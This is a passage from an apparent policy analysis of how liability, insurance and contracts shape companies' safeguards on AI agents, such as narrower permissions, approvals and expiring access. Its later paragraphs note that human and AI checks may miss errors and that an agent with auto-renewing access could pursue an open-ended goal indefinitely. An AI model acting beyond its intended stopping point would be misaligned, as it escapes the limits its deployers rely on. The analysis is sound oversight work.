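A developer would probably resist that contract or charge more for it. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) describes disputes that insurers expect, in which a business blames the developer of its agent and the developer replies that the business configured the agent badly or gave it too much access. Developers that expect such disputes may write limits on access into their contracts. Those limits would give deployers another reason to narrow an agent's permissions, but not its goals.

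Some companies will be uninsured even if they want cover. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurers moved from policies that didn't mention AI to either explicit cover or absolute exclusions. Going uninsured by choice mainly appeals to judgment-proof companies, which couldn't pay a large award anyway.

If the deployer can't rely on the contract or on a lack of insurance, it has to choose between safeguards and the bounded agent. Narrower permissions stop being worthwhile once it expects to pay for more than half of the harm, and approvals stop being worthwhile above 60%. Without these safeguards, it would choose the bounded agent at 25%. The safeguards therefore more than double the share of harm that the deployer must expect to pay for before it gives up the open-ended goal.

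Approvals may become less effective over time, which would make the bounded agent more attractive. Catalini and colleagues argue that people learn to check work by doing it themselves. If agents take over junior employees' work, fewer people will gain the experience to spot a bad contract. Companies may then use other AI systems to check their agents, but these may miss the same errors and give companies false confidence. In the table's example, approvals stop being worthwhile if the extra harm they let through rises from $300,000 to about $560,000. This predicted decline is theoretical, and a company will respond to it only if it notices the extra harm or has to pay for it.

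Permissions can sometimes provide the limit that the goal lacks. Suppose the manufacturer tells its agent to "reduce our supplier costs" but lets the agent's access to the contract software expire at the end of each quarter. The agent then has to stop making deals until somebody renews its access. A cap on the number of contracts it can change would have a similar effect. An insurer can check an expiry date much more easily than the wording of an instruction, so pressure to narrow permissions could give some open-ended agents a stopping point. But if the access renews automatically, the agent can carry on indefinitely.
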